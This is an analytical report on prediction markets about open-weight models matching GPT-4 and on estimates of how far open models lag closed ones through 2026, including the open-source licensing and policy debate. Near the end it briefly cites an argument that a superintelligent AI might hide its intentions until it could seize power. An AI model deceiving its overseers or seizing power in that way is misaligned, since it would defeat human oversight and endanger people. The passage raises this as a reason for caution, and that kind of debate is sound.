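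The trader asked whether the market would resolve Yes only if there was no evidence of contamination. That condition would not have helped. Yang and colleagues applied OpenAI's check to their models and found no evidence of contamination, because the check searches for matching text and rewording the questions had removed the matches. Meta's check on Llama 3.1 also searched for matching text, so it would have missed reworded questions too.

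Yang and colleagues proposed a better check, which is to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test question and use a strong language model to judge whether any of them is really the same question. But this requires access to the training data, which Meta kept private. They also recommended writing new exams and using each only once.

None of this means that Meta cheated. Llama 3.1 405B did well on many different tests, including obscure ones that nobody would bother to train for. The rule was flawed because oldmacdonald's stated concern was misuse, and someone could have satisfied the rule in 2023 with a model of no use to a criminal. No answer from oldmacdonald to the trader's question survives.

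### Which GPT-4?

Elon and FedorShabashev both left it unclear which version of GPT-4 an open model had to match, and whether Llama 3.1 405B qualifies depends on the version.

In Elon's Manifold market, Llama 3.1 405B very likely qualified if "GPT-4" meant the original version, since smaller open models had clearly beaten that version on Arena-Hard-Auto, a similar test. A Yes was much less certain if GPT-4o also counted. One trader asked whether it did, but neither that question nor "Which GPT-4?" has a visible answer.

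A trader who held Yes shares answered "Any of them" on FedorShabashev's Manifold market. This could mean that an open model had to beat just one version of GPT-4, or that it had to beat all of them. Llama 3.1 405B easily met the first standard, since it ranked above GPT-4 Turbo, but it failed the second that summer because GPT-4o was ahead. The price of 94% in September suggests that traders had the easier standard in mind.

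The oldest version of GPT-4 may not have been the easiest to beat. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that visitors preferred GPT-4's March 2023 version to its June successor. LMSYS brought the March version back to collect 1,000 new votes, and it still did well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's June version scored slightly higher than its March one, 1112 points to 1106, but its November version scored lower than both.

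The rule also had no minimum margin. By the Elo formula, a 6-point lead means winning 1 / (1 + 10^(−6/400)) ≈ 50.9% of contests, so a difference that no user would notice could have decided the market. FedorShabashev gave two dates for the final comparison, 31 December and the last update before 20 December, so a model that joined the leaderboard between them would have counted only under the later date.

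JonEzeiza's market required an open model to match GPT-4 on at least three standard benchmarks that weren't specialised in maths, coding or another narrow skill. That excludes GSM8K and HumanEval, where Llama's lead over the original GPT-4 was clearest. MMLU, ARC and the reading test DROP remain, and Llama was ahead on all three, but ARC and DROP are fairly narrow too. The market was still unresolved in July 2025.

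Metaculus avoided most of these problems in question 19019, which named the original GPT-4 and required only a model "at least as capable", so a tie was enough. That question resolved Yes, and so did Metaculus's question 16592, even though the title of 16592 has the term "open-source".

RyanBeck and colleagues asked whether there would be a frontier open-source model. Metaculus resolved the question No for 1 January 2024 and Yes for 1 January 2025, and annulled the part about 2026.

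### Is Llama open source?

Meta called Llama 3.1 405B open source when it released the model, but its paper describes the model as "openly available" under the Llama 3 Community License. *The State of the Art Is Open* noted that the licence allows a range of commercial uses. However, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta, and everyone has to follow an acceptable use policy that forbids certain purposes.

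The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected because of these restrictions. OSI is the non-profit that maintains the definition the trader had linked to under MarlonK's market. Under that definition, a licence can't exclude particular people or uses, and Meta's licence excludes some of each.

In October 2024 OSI published a separate definition for AI. Under this definition, the developer must release the weights and the code used to train and run the model, on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but doesn't have to publish all the data. This weakens the trader's argument that copyright would always force a No, since a company can describe text it has no right to republish.

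Llama 3.1 405B fails this definition too. Its licence restrictions alone disqualify it, and Meta also discloses little about the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the mix as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. It explains how Meta filtered the text but not which sources it came from, so nobody could put together an equivalent dataset from the description.

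Meta responded that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that the older ones don't suit today's models. This is partly right, because the older definition concerns source code, and a file of weights isn't source code in the usual sense. But the argument doesn't apply to the restrictions on who may use the model and for what, which mean the same thing for a language model as for any other software.

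This dispute hardly matters to someone worried about proliferation, since criminals ignore licences. Metaculus 19019 had the best wording for that worry, because "widely available for download" describes what people feared and would also cover a stolen model on a file-sharing network. DanielKokotajlo's title is almost as good. Oldmacdonald's definition of "open" was slightly too broad, because it would include a model released only to a few approved researchers, though Meta's first LLaMA leaked soon after a release of that kind.

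People who cared about software freedom, meaning the right to study, change and share a program for any purpose, needed almost the opposite question, because the licence mattered most to them. JonEzeiza accepted any licence. MarlonK's market came closest, with its "verifiably open source" and public codebase criteria, but it needed to define both. If MarlonK had said yes to the trader who linked to OSI's definition, Llama 3.1 405B would not have counted, and traders could have gone back to betting on whether some other model would.

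## How far behind closed models have open models been since?

Most estimates since mid-2024 put the best open models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is 93 days. The estimates vary partly because the gap differs between skills and partly because people measure it differently.

### Counting from GPT-4

To measure a lag, researchers usually take an open model's score and look for the earliest closed model that did at least as well:

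lag = release date of the open model − release date of the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score.

Manifold's *Delay from the best “closed-source” model release …* copies one of about 30 questions that Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers in *You should forecast the future of AI*. The question measures the time from the day a broad audience can first use a closed model to the day people can download an open model that matches it. To match, the open model needs an equal average score over a diverse range of benchmarks.

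Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 497 days (about 16 months) after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. But Carlini wrote of "a two year delay" between the two models, and thought the delay had been fairly steady since GPT-2.

He gave no start date. He may have counted from the end of GPT-4's training, which Cloutier and colleagues place in August 2022, 218 days before its release. That gives 715 days, or 23.5 months. But Carlini's own rule is to count from public release, so 16 months is the better figure for GPT-4.

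Applied strictly, the rule gives a much shorter lag for Llama 3.1 405B, because that model was somewhat better than the original GPT-4. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 on its index, Llama at 128.1 and GPT-4o at 128.4. GPT-4o came out 71 days before Llama. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also finds a lag of 71 days, using a different index. But its chart starts in May 2024, so it would miss any earlier closed model that had reached Llama's score.

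GPT-4's level of ability was available only through a company's service for 16 months, which matters to someone worried about that ability spreading. Someone choosing a model would care more that, by the time that ability became downloadable, the best open model matched a closed model only ten weeks old.

Even the 16-month figure depends on how strictly one defines a match. Epoch treats two models as equal if the difference in their scores could be noise, so it counts DeepSeek-V2, an open model with a score of 125, as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. By that standard, Llama 3.1 405B wasn't the first open model to match GPT-4.

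### What later measurements found

In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* cites this estimate as evidence against a prediction that open models would fall far behind once the leading companies stopped publishing their methods.

Epoch AI revisited the question in October 2025. It compared the dates on which closed and open models reached each level of its index, and averaged the gaps since January 2023. The result was about 3.5 months, and Epoch was 90% confident that the true average lay between 1.1 and 5.3. That average includes the 14-month wait for GPT-4's level, so open models must have matched other levels much faster.

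For its next estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag was six months. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because Epoch had changed its method and four months is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error.

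A 2026 analysis by the makers of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, measured the lag differently, using score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually set five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold was the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The best open models of 2026 were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers shouldn't be able to see. The gap had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

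Governments care most about particular skills, above all hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the long exercises, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

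*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives Epoch's estimate for the next version, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. The Decoder reports that another 2026 study, by Lyptus Research, estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

According to Raschka, whose figure is the most recent, the leading open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

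Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post from about six months earlier, had predicted that the lag would reach zero on that same day, 3 December. It fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on another general index and extended the line to zero. The post was half a joke, but it also shows that a line of best fit is not a reliable way to predict the lag.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
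|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average for 2026 | 4 months (6 if strict) |
| Makers of WeirdML | 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Makers of WeirdML | 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
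| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The most informative disagreement is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and Epoch AI thinks developers of open models probably do this more. If so, public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities, and the four-month estimate is too low. For example, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, though Kimi K3 may outscore it on the tests they chose.

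Private benchmarks can overstate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. Some companies with closed models have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. The true lag on unfamiliar tasks may therefore be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months, though WeirdML's developers suspect the lag is longer for real work.

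The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs, three months more than on its general index.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag on different dates. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days of Raschka's figure are the time since then. AISI compares release dates, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say Epoch's cyber estimate counts back from "today". GLM-5.3 had probably been out for several weeks by then. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at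 hacking* (2026). Epoch's estimate of six to seven months would be closer to AISI's range if it were measured at release.

All these estimates count from the day a closed model became public, but companies have their models earlier than that. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it, which is a large gap. Companies may also withhold a model or give it only to selected customers, and the index leaves out models that outsiders can't test. So the lag behind what closed companies have privately is longer than any figure in the table, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

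The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models are improving faster. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind. It uses data from METR, a group that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/2.75) ≈ 3 times as long.

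### Catching up, or following?

People drew two lessons from Llama 3.1 405B. The first was that open models keep catching up. A trader on Yudkowsky's market wrote that the gap "is closed with 405b", with a year and a half still to go. The second was that open models had reached a fixed standard while the frontier kept advancing.

Epoch AI rates Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model for 51 days, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024. The o1 series were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they opened a new gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the index by November 2026, 48 points above the original GPT-4.

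Cloutier and colleagues think the gap opens and closes in cycles. A closed company finds a new way to make models more capable and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and copy it. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues treat Opus 4.5 as the start of the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, and conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

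Three eras are too few to establish a rule like that, especially when the people proposing it also chose where each era begins and which tests count. Their article also reports that open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, a closed model from the same era as Opus 4.5, which fits the rule less neatly. Still, all these figures measure how long open models took to match a particular closed model, so they can be compared directly with the 16 months for GPT-4, and all are much shorter. Closed companies keep the lead, but open models now match each release sooner.

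Later prediction markets were about closed models' lead over open ones. A Metaculus question by RyanBeck and colleagues on whether there would be a frontier open-source model resolved Yes for 1 January 2025. "Frontier" can hardly have meant level with the best closed model, because DeepSeek-V3 had 132 points on Epoch's index at that time and OpenAI's o1 had 141. Metaculus annulled the part about 2026, and searches turned up no reason why. The decision can't have been based on the models available in 2026, because Metaculus resolved the question on 21 October 2025.

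Yudkowsky's market on LeCun's claim resolved No at the start of 2026, with 403 traders. Traders pointed out how close open models had come, and one argued in late 2025 that a Kimi model matched the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost. But to resolve Yes, open models had to either fill the leaderboards, with closed models far behind, or account for most business spending on running models, and anything hard to judge counted as No. The resolution is therefore good evidence that open models didn't dominate, but very little evidence of how far behind they were.

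Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?* shows how hard "winning" is to judge. Its criteria were total output, real-world use and prestige, judged from comments, search trends and the mood on Twitter. After the deadline, one user proposed resolving it at 25%. The user started with open models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That share was about 30%, and the user subtracted five points for open models' lower prestige.

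Another trader objected that OpenRouter handles a tiny and unrepresentative share of the world's use. It had processed about 137 trillion tokens in all of 2025, while Google had processed nearly 1,000 trillion in one month. The ruling went from 25% to a proposed 5% and ended at 7%, which was the market price, so traders who had spent years predicting a ruling were paid according to their own prediction.

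Carlini's questions are directly about the lag, but hardly anyone has bet on them. The stored prices imply an expected lag of 9.3 months in 2027 (two traders) and 14 months in 2030 (four traders). A commenter on Manifold's version of the 2027 question called a lag of 24 months "almost mathematically impossible" after DeepSeek-R1.

### What a few months are worth

By 2026 the dispute over open weights had moved from researchers to companies and governments. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter in favour of open weights from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred others. Anthropic didn't sign. It said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander found this ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. According to Mozilla, Washington debated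 a ban and decided against it.

People who favour open release see a lag of months as a small drawback. AISI notes that users of open models can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and rely on it without fearing that a company will change or withdraw it. The open models AISI tested were also much cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both always solved. Alexander thinks that without open models, people could become "corporate serfs", dependent on whatever a few companies allow.

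People who fear open release can treat the lag as time to prepare. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model had similar abilities. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Epoch's estimate also matches GLM-5.3 to closed models from roughly the spring of 2026. The head start was clearly useful, although after a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and everyone has to install it.

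Openness can help defenders as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt much faster than defenders, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

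Alexander is neutral. He puts the lag at about six months and says it has been stable for several years, though open models took longer than that to reach GPT-4's level and were at parity with closed ones in summer 2024. He argues that if closed companies learn to control their models, they will have those six months to warn everyone about what open models will soon be able to do. He would act in advance against a superintelligent AI that might seize power, because it would hide its intentions until it was too late. He would wait to act against criminal misuse, because he thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and fail, whereas governments will respond quickly once hackers cause serious damage.

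This argument depends on a small disaster coming before a large one. Alexander concedes that this might not happen with bioterrorism. Attempts are rare and AI improves fast, so nobody may try during the period when a model helps only a little. He also doesn't address the problem that people will already have copies of the model that caused the first disaster, even if a government then stops the next release by banning open models.
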